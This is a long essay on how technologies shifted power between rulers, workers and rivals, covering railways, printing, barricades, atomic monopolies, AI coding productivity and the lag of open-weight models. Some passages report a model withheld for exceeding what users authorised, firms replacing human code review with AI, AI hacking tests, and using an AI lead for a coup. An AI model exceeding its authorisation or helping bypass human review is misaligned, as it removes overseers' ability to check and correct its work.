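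Russian railway workers gained and lost such influence within three months. In October 1905 they stopped most of the network, and within two weeks Tsar Nicholas II had promised an elected parliament. In December, workers in Moscow rose against him. The line from St Petersburg kept running, and the government used it to bring in the guards regiment that crushed the uprising.

Control of electricity shifted too, though for different reasons. American utilities escaped regulation by city governments as their networks grew, and investors combined them into holding companies. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned part of the industry. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break them up.

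Some people were essential to a new technology but gained very little power from it. *Perpetually Laborious* (2003), a history of the calculation behind electrical networks, emphasises that it was laborious and needed from the beginning. People had to do it by hand or with simple instruments until electronic computers took it over. Programmers then became essential, and they mostly used their scarcity to get high pay. They have rarely gone on strike, and the concessions Russia made to them in 2022 benefited programmers themselves.

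### Ding's case for spreading technology widely

All of this concerns power inside a country, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why technological revolutions have made some countries more powerful than others. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, which takes decades, and not by being first to dominate a few new industries, as the older "leading sector" theory holds. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews the book.

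That takes what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning schools, training and professional standards that turn out large numbers of people who can apply the technology, not just a few brilliant inventors. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises his explanation that Japan did not do so because America had many more software engineers and computer scientists to put computers to use in ordinary businesses. He thinks the United States is likewise better placed than China to spread AI, though he admits that such forecasts are speculative.

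If Ding is right, a ruler who wants to keep up with foreign rivals has to educate many people and then depend on them. Foreign rivalry would protect the leverage of ordinary citizens, as it did when states needed mass armies. But that leverage would not necessarily bring political rights. The Soviet Union trained more engineers than the United States for decades, but did not hold a competitive national election until 1989.

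Japan is also a less convincing case than it looks. Its share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, its workforce soon began to shrink, and it had about half as many people as the United States. Any of these could explain much of the gap. Ding's main historical evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which are too few to separate the effect of skills from other differences between the countries.

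### Roads and nuclear reactors

Some technologies may favour central control whoever builds them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that fit many political arrangements from those that nearly require a particular one. Roads can connect people to jobs or cut poor districts off from work, depending on the route planners choose. A nuclear power station needs a scientific, industrial and military elite to run and guard it under any government.

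The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is closer to the reactor. He argues that dictatorships did badly in the late twentieth century because nobody could process a whole country's information in one place, and that AI might remove this handicap. David Stasavage, who studied war and inheritance taxes with Scheve, found a similar pattern among early rulers, who often shared power with councils because only their subjects knew what the land produced. Once officials could map and measure the land, rulers could tax it without asking their subjects.

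The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks AI is more like a road, and that it could greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people design it for that purpose and keep working at it. The history of electricity supports him. In 1920 Lenin made electrification a central state plan. In the United States, private utilities left about nine farms in ten without power until the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending to farmer-owned cooperatives. Within twenty years most farms had electricity.

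American farmers got those loans partly because they could vote. Risse's answer works only while the people who would benefit from a democratic design still have enough influence to insist on one. AI also seems to fit both sides of Winner's distinction. Training the most capable models requires data centres that only a few companies and states can afford, while anyone with a good computer can run a small open-weight model.

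### Could AI supply its own complements?

An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train an electrician, but AI might be able to do the equivalent by writing the software that connects it to an office's records, teaching the staff, reorganising the work and checking the results. If so, people with the kinds of skills that earlier inventions made valuable would gain much less from AI, and a country could spread AI without the broad base of trained people that Ding describes.

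In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho gives four reasons to expect AI to differ from earlier automation. First, industrial machines took over manual tasks and people moved up to work that required thinking, but AI competes for that work too, so there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". Second, a single AI system can do a wide range of tasks, which no industrial machine could. Third, a company can sell AI everywhere at once, so withdrawing it could harm a whole country. Carvalho compares such a withdrawal to a national strike. Fourth, AI matters so much to national security that governments will shield the companies that make it and draw them into the state.

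Like Drago and Laine, Carvalho fears that the rich would stop supporting public education once they no longer needed other people's work. People might also stop learning skills that AI already has, making them even easier to replace. He considers this catastrophe unlikely but worth attention, and accepts that AI may turn out much like previous automation.

His argument about national security is the least convincing, because he treats industry as vital to security only in major wars. Prussia planned railways for its army in peacetime, and Britain's navy always depended on its shipyards. His claims about thinking and generality are stronger, because the complements that kept people necessary in the past were mostly knowledge and judgement. Whether AI can supply those is partly an empirical question. Software is the best place to look for an answer, because AI is more advanced there than in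 most other work and programmers leave a record of every step.

### More code, not many more programs

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They did not compare developers within the same year because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. They also repeated the analysis with coding tools that did not use AI, to check that their results did not simply reflect bursts of activity.

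The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Batches of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people, who still review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage of work in which AI's contribution *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, that gives

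output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Increasing *A* tenfold raises output by 26%, and no amount of AI can raise it more than that while *H* stays at 1. But if AI also took over the human part and raised *H* tenfold, output would rise tenfold. So AI could add little to output today and still add a great deal once it replaces the last human stage. The same pattern applies to automating the last of the three kinds of cooperation a ruler needs.

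Another bottleneck came after release. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the results could be better.

### How one company got around its reviewers

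An employer can also respond to a human bottleneck by removing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

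The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase in output to AI and the rest of the growth to company-wide trends. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so the results are probably better than most firms would get.

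The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, but counting undone changes misses many defects.

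These reviewers were scarce and everyone was waiting for them, which should have given them leverage. But the company could send work around them, so they saw less of it. A bottleneck protects people only if their employer cannot bypass them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that one company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code. Companies are using AI in place of human reviewers even though it has been a poor replacement so far. In the same study's survey, developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

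Something similar may be happening in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. The eight-point gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Companies may also review their private code more carefully.

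A government would face only some of these limits. A ruler can order a tax office to use new software and citizens to deal with it, whereas people can choose not to download a new app. He might also tolerate more mistakes than a business with competitors could. An undetected fault in a police database could still hurt him, and he would need somebody who understood the system to find the fault.

Old systems may slow a president who wants to automate an agency more than reviewers do. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Factory owners had a similar problem with their steam-era buildings, but David pointed out that a firm's records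 and procedures don't wear out as buildings do, so nothing forces the firm to replace them. In 2025 the US tax authority still kept its main taxpayer records on a system from the 1960s. To automate the agency, a president would first have to rebuild that system or rely on the few people who still understood it.

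## How long exclusive control of decisive technologies lasted

Some governments and companies have had technologies that their rivals could not buy. The longer such exclusive control lasts, the more its holder can do before anyone else can respond.

The strictest form of exclusive control is *sole possession*, in which nobody else has the technology. A holder has a *lead in quality* when rivals have the technology but their versions work less well. A holder controls a *choke point* when it owns a route or supply that others need, which it can close or watch even if everyone understands the technology. Stealing a blueprint can end sole possession but does little against a choke point. By 1892 engineers in many countries knew how submarine telegraph cables worked, but British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables, and a country that wanted its own needed years to lay them.

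### How nine cases ended

| Technology and holder | Kind of control | Start | End | Cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire, a burning liquid for war at sea (Byzantine Empire) | Sole possession | About 672 | About 1200 | The Byzantines seem to have lost the knowledge themselves |
| Water-powered cotton spinning (Britain) | Sole possession | 1771 | 1790 in the United States | Defection: Samuel Slater, a trained mill worker, emigrated despite a ban |
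| Submarine telegraph cables (British companies) | Choke point | 1866 | 1920s | Rivals laid cables, and long-distance radio bypassed them |
| Reading Enigma, Germany's cipher machine (Poland, then Britain and its allies) | Sole possession | 1932 | 1945 | Germany's defeat |
| Nene jet engine (Britain) | Lead in quality | 1944 | 1947 | Purchase: the Soviet Union bought engines and copied them |
| Atomic bomb (United States) | Sole possession | July 1945 | August 1949 | Espionage and Soviet research |
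| Hydrogen bomb (United States) | Sole possession | November 1952 | November 1955 | Mainly independent invention |
| Reconnaissance satellites (United States) | Sole possession | August 1960 | April 1962 | Independent development |
| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ, a British intelligence agency) | Sole possession | 1970 | 1976 | Independent invention, then publication |

Since 1945, none of these cases of sole possession has lasted more than seven years, but their lengths depend on what counts as having the technology. The American hydrogen device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller weapon that got part of its energy from fusion. If that weapon counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American monopoly lasted nine months. The monopoly arguably never existed if the bomb must also be light enough for an aircraft to carry,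 because the United States did not test one like that until 1954.

Some holders gained little from being first. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973. GCHQ made little use of the discovery and kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and others made it the basis of secure online shopping.

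Codebreaking was valuable only as long as Germany did not know about it, which limited how freely Britain could act on what it read. Codebreaking was also easy to interrupt. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines of its Atlantic submarines, and Britain could not read their messages for ten months.

Britain's control of the cables was useful for longer, even though it was incomplete. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the Channel. In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister therefore used an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain to send Mexico an offer of alliance. British codebreakers read the telegram, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

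Nine famous cases are a biased sample. Historians remember technologies that mattered, so the table omits many monopolies on useless inventions. It also omits brief leads that nobody thought worth recording, which makes exclusive control look longer than it usually was. Leaving out secrets that have never come out makes it look shorter. The table would have lacked the Enigma codebreaking before 1974, when the British government let a former officer publish a book about it, and the GCHQ case before 1997.

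### Why rivals are slow to copy

In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes that sprayed Greek fire, along with some of the liquid, but no source records them using it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) builds a theory on the difference between having a weapon and being able to fight with it.

Horowitz argued that an innovation's spread depends on how much money and *organisational capital* it requires. It needs less money when civilians already buy the underlying technology. Organisational capital is his term for an armed force's ability to change how it works. He expected to find more of it in organisations that are younger, spend money on experiments or define their purpose broadly.

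Battleships were expensive but required little reorganisation. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, and Germany began building its own version the next year. Aircraft carriers were also expensive, and navies had to reorganise to use them, which meant training pilots and deck crews and persuading admirals to give up their faith in the battleship. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. The Soviet Union did not launch a full-sized carrier until 1985, even though it could build nuclear submarines.

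Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little. Many newer groups adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz attributes this to the older groups' settled habits. They may also have feared losing supporters, and it is hard to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of habit.

The theory's predictions for AI are mixed. Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running it at scale takes a lot of money, and getting full value from it takes the kind of reorganisation that factory owners put off for decades. A rival might have the same model within months and still need years to use it as effectively as the leader. But the leader might also use it poorly. A new company or a small rebel group could get more out of an older model than a ministry gets out of the best one.

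### Why the atomic monopoly did not bring lasting domination

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. During that time the Soviet Union consolidated its control of eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason was the small stockpile. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. The bombs were also hard to deliver. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach most targets, so American plans depended on allies such as Britain.

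In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The United States would still have needed millions of soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union, and it had sent most of its troops home. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere had protested that demobilisation was too slow.

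American leaders were also unwilling to use the bomb again. President Truman told advisers in July 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. He kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency. During the Berlin blockade, the United States and Britain flew in food and coal instead of threatening to bomb Moscow.

American leaders did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied details of the American design, which the Soviet Union copied.

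AI would remove some of these limits. A company that alone had an AI system could copy it as many times as its chips allowed, so a small stockpile would not hold it back for long. A cyberattack would not need foreign airfields. But occupying a country would still take soldiers or a very large number of robots.

Fewer people would also be able to block the use of AI for moral reasons. Truman, his advisers, the civilian agency, the bomber crews and the British government could all have obstructed an atomic war. Davidson and colleagues fear that a single chief executive or senior official could demand exclusive access to the most capable AI systems on grounds of security or productivity.

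### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have tried to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best private ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. It combined the results of many tests into one index and, for each day, found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

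That comparison is lenient because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. The stricter figure may be more accurate, since the average difference in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

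The lag also changes from day to day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

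The lag seems somewhat longer for computer hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

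AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so this estimate does not show that the gap had widened again.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

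### Capabilities that companies keep back

All these lags start from the day a company releases a model, but its staff may have been using it for months by then. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

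The public may not have access to everything a released model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that AISI had a version without the public version's protections against cyberattacks. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so a real company might have been harder to attack. AISI nevertheless regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

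Anthropic has also withheld research results. On 30 November 2026 it published four papers, produced with unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. It had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The main result was a theoretical attack that is much slower than existing methods at the key sizes people really use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that Toby Murray, a computer scientist, therefore saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long". If the attack had been practical, one company, a few cryptographers and one government would have known of the weakness before anyone else. Secrecy would have given defenders time to prepare, but it would also have given those few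 people a chance to exploit the weakness.

Withholding a model does not stop competitors from building an equal one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI notes some people consider as good on a range of hacking tests. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No company had exclusive control, but all three are American, so the US government could in principle gain early access to all their best models and keep others from using them, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's in June.

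Restricting access to a model for even a few months can be useful to defenders who get it first and repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open-weight models had made such restrictions pointless, but that was premature because AISI's comparison did not show when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

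### Is a four-month lag reassuring?

A four-month lead is far shorter than the atomic monopoly, but AI may change much more in four months than nuclear weapons did. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's capability. The table sets *L* to four months, Epoch's general lag, and to seven months, the upper end of AISI's range.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
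|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The first two rows are closer to current measurements. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives an advantage of about 1.7 times. "Capability" here means the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and doubling that length does not make the model's owner twice as powerful.

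For some purposes, a small advantage can be decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, failed every attempt to break into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A defender with only the older model would have learned little from it about the coming attack.

The bottom row describes what could happen if AI sped up its own development. If the leader's AI improved four times as fast, its capability would double every month instead of every four months. The follower might still be only four months behind, but the leader's advantage would have grown from 2 times to 16 times. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy from more than one supplier, so that no small group has such an advantage to itself. Followers might also speed up by using the leader's published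 models, unless the leader stopped publishing them.

Whether such an advantage leads to lasting power depends on what the leader can finish before the others catch up. Four months is enough time to carry out a coup, which may take only days, but probably not to build factories and an army of robots. If the leader used those months to arrest opponents or take over the chip supply, the others would not undo that by catching up later.

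Open-weight models also do not give everyone equal power, because people need chips to run them. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised processors, so most people who download the model cannot run it. The best open-weight model that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below the top one on a general index, a much larger gap than the four-month lag suggests.

When a model's files become public, its developer loses exclusive control of it, but whoever has the most chips still has an advantage. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies. If the leader runs a million copies, the rival runs 100,000, and a search that takes the leader a day takes the rival ten days, provided the work divides evenly among the copies.

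How much that advantage matters depends on the task. A single attack needs few copies of a model. AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Reading every citizen's messages or running a tax office takes far more copies, running constantly. Open-weight models will therefore probably end a ruler's monopoly on hacking well before they let anyone else administer or watch a whole country.

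## How quickly rulers and their challengers adapted to new tools

Exclusive control of a technology ends when a rival gets it too, but rivals can often defeat a tool they do not have. For example, an army could defeat people behind barricades without building its own. During the adaptation lag, the time before the other side finds an effective response, the side with the tool can make gains that outlast its advantage, such as a new constitution or the removal of a king.

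The start and end dates of a lag are both debatable. German printers had been at work for more than sixty years before pamphlets split the Church, so the lag for printing depends on whether we count from the invention or from the use that frightened rulers. The end date is debatable because a response can work in one country and fail in another. The table shows one reasonable set of dates.

| First effective use | Answer | Lag |
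|---|---|---|
| Printing presses, about 1450 | Mainz censorship edict, 1485 | About 35 years |
| Reformation pamphlets, 1517 | Papal Index of banned books, 1559 | 42 years |
| English ban on William Tyndale's New Testament, 1526 | Tyndale's book with a false imprint, 1528 | 2 years |
| Barricades in Paris, July 1830 | Massed troops in Paris, June 1848 | 18 years |
| Mass nonviolent campaigns, 1989 | More effective repression, 2010s | 20 to 30 years |

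Other dates would give very different lags. Counting from 1588, when Parisians first built barricades on a large scale, would make the army's lag 260 years. But the French authorities had already used the winning tactics in 1827, three years before the lag in the table begins.

### Printing and censorship

The Church used printing before it tried to control it. Until 1475 the most important printing towns were mainly the seats of bishops, according to the University Library of Bern's *Media change*. Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, had a prayer book printed in 1479 mainly so that all his priests would use the same text, as Kawohl argues in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*. During a feud with a noble family, Rudolf also sent messengers to nearby cities to read out his printed broadsheets and post them in public. Other churchmen took longer to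 understand the press. In Freising in 1487, proofreaders checked every copy of a new prayer book, although checking one would have been enough.

On 22 March 1485 Archbishop Berthold of Mainz forbade anyone to translate books into German, or sell the translations, without his censors' approval. Offenders faced excommunication, fines and the loss of their books. Berthold argued that German was too poor a language for scripture and that uneducated readers would misunderstand it. His spiritual authority covered ten other dioceses, including Augsburg, but he governed only the areas around Mainz and Aschaffenburg. Printers in Augsburg published complete German Bibles in 1487 and 1490, so this early response to printing was apparently ineffective.

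A preacher without a press was much easier to stop. In 1476 a shepherd named Hans Böhm called for an end to taxes and class distinctions, allegedly before crowds of up to 40,000 near Würzburg. Rudolf had him arrested and burned that July. Martin Luther, the monk whose protest of 1517 began the Reformation, could reach more people without gathering them in one place. Printers produced more than a dozen editions of one of his short sermons in 1518. The emperor banned Luther's writings in 1521, but the ruler of Saxony protected him, and in 1522 Luther published the kind of German New Testament Berthold had wanted to prevent. Because Böhm had neither a press nor a prince's protection, we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two saved Luther.

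Pope Paul IV's Index of 1559 banned everything by some 550 authors, along with many individual titles. Universities in Paris and Louvain had published similar lists in the 1540s, and Rome softened its list in 1564. The Index had no legal force in Protestant countries and could be useful there. In 1627 Thomas James, Oxford's former librarian, published a list of banned books as a guide to what the library should buy.

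Challengers often adapted faster than the censors. In 1526 merchants smuggled Tyndale's English New Testament into England in bales of cloth, and the Bishop of London burned copies that autumn. In 1528 Tyndale published another book in Antwerp, with a last page that falsely named a printer in Marburg. According to a Tudor chronicler, the bishop also bought New Testaments to burn, and Tyndale spent the money on a better edition. The authorities in the Low Countries executed Tyndale in 1536. In 1538 Henry VIII's government ordered every parish church to have an English Bible, and the version printed for that purpose in 1539 drew heavily on Tyndale's work.

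In Spain the same methods failed. Spanish exiles in Geneva printed a New Testament in 1556 with a title page that gave Venice as the place of printing, and Julián Hernández smuggled copies to Seville. Inquisitors caught him in 1557 and arrested many of the people he had supplied. By the early 1560s they had destroyed organised Protestantism in the country. The Spanish Inquisition could pursue suspects from one city to the next, whereas a German printer in trouble could move to a town with a different ruler.

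### Barricades against armies

In *The Insurgent Barricade*, Traugott (2010) argues that much of the value of barricades, built from paving stones and overturned carts, was social. People who built one together found out how many of their neighbours would help. Soldiers had to stop in front of it, which gave the crowd a chance to win them over. In July 1830 Parisians built about 4,000 barricades in three days and brought down King Charles X. The army's main force was never beaten in the fighting, but the small detachments it left behind were too isolated to resist the crowd's appeals.

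The army first responded to barricades with artillery. French governments had rarely fired cannon at their own citizens before 1830, but they did so routinely afterwards. Insurgents adapted by building some barricades in a V shape, so that cannonballs pressed the stones more tightly together. They also put a second barricade 50 or 100 yards behind the first and fired from the windows above. These improvements took few resources, were easy to copy and made barricades stronger, but they didn't help insurgents talk to soldiers whose officers kept them at a distance.

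In February 1848 commanders again sent troops out as soon as people began to build barricades and lost some of them to the crowd, and King Louis-Philippe abdicated. When new barricades went up in June, General Louis-Eugène Cavaignac refused to spread his forces out. "I remember 1830 and I remember last February," he told members of parliament. He let the revolt develop, gathered his troops and then attacked its centres with overwhelming force. The army crushed the revolt in four days.

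The Paris authorities had already used Cavaignac's method in 1827, when they held back until they had assembled enough troops and then won easily. Their opponents accused them of letting the riots grow on purpose, and Traugott suggests that this criticism may explain why commanders did the opposite in 1830. The government therefore had an effective answer 21 years before the army settled on it.

Railways and telegraphs made it easier for governments to suppress uprisings. In May 1849 the Saxon and Prussian governments brought in troops by train to attack barricades in Dresden. In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte used the telegraph to direct provincial officials against resistance to his coup. In Paris about 30,000 soldiers attacked roughly 1,200 insurgents at two in the afternoon, and most of the resistance was over by four.

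The wide boulevards that Baron Haussmann built in Paris in the 1850s and 1860s probably get too much credit for preventing revolts. Insurgents had blocked broad streets before the rebuilding and did so again afterwards. Traugott finds little reason to think the rebuilding was meant to prevent revolts. He believes it mattered mostly because it pushed rebellious workers out of the centre.

In 1871 the Paris Commune, a radical government that held the city for two months, set up a commission to build barricades professionally. It hired several hundred labourers and as many as 1,500 women to sew sandbags. The commission's huge fortifications were useless against the national army, while one improvised barricade with a hundred defenders held up two regiments for two hours. The army retook the city within a week and killed thousands of people, many after they had surrendered.

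Engels inspected barricades for the insurgents of Elberfeld in 1849, but by 1895, when he wrote his *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, he considered such fighting largely obsolete. Even in its best years, he wrote, the barricade was "more of a moral than a material force" (World Socialist Movement translation). He thought street fighting could still succeed late in a revolution if the insurgents had larger forces and attacked openly. The abridged text printed in 1895 left that passage out, which made him look more opposed to force than he was. The revolution of February 1917 bore out his emphasis on morale, because it succeeded once the Petrograd garrison changed sides.

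By then many challengers had turned to mass parties and general strikes. Germany's Social Democrats won almost a quarter of the vote in 1893, and in the same year Belgian strikers forced parliament to extend the franchise. If these tools were the answer to Cavaignac's tactics, challengers took about 45 years to find it.

### Why nonviolent campaigns began to fail more often

In the twentieth century, mass nonviolent campaigns became the most successful way to bring down a government from below. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, extending Chenoweth's earlier count with Stephan. Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it overthrew the government or won independence within a year of its peak. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in each decade, with a high of 65% in the 1990s. From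 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which describes Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. This figure covers a narrower group of movements than the 34% success rate, so it does not mean that the rate has since fallen to 10%.

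The fall in the success rate also overstates how much safer governments became. Protesters began 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade. A success rate of one third would mean 32 successful campaigns in the 2010s, while even a rate of one half would mean 30 in the decade before. Rulers may have defeated a larger share of campaigns without losing power any less often.

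Chenoweth considers whether governments have learned to counter mass protest. It used to surprise them, but now they take it seriously and infiltrate movements to divide them or provoke them into violence. Peace Science Digest adds that governments have become better at keeping elites loyal and security forces from defecting. Russia's government reacted quickly after protesters overturned a rigged election in Ukraine in 2004. It sponsored a loyal youth movement in 2005 and tightened control of independent organisations in 2006. President Putin's circle kept power when large protests reached Moscow in 2011.

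Chenoweth nevertheless attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on demonstrations, which are easy to call through social media, and less on strikes, which take longer to prepare but do more damage. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half.

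Smaller movements could explain the whole decline even if governments had learned nothing. Suppose large campaigns succeed 60% of the time and small ones 20%. If three-quarters of campaigns are large, half of all campaigns succeed. If only 35% are large, the overall rate falls to 34%. But the rate would fall just as far if the mix stayed the same and governments learned to defeat more of the large campaigns, cutting their success rate to 39%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare campaigns of similar size in different decades.

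Even that comparison would miss some of what governments do. If an infiltrator provokes a riot and families then stay at home, a researcher will record a smaller movement with a violent fringe, although the government caused both. Chenoweth gives repression more weight in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an Epicenter interview with Harvard's Weatherhead Center that describes an "age of smart repression" in which regimes have caught up with whatever advantage the internet gave activists. Both explanations are probably right, since weak organisation makes a movement easier to infiltrate.

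### What made the lag shorter or longer

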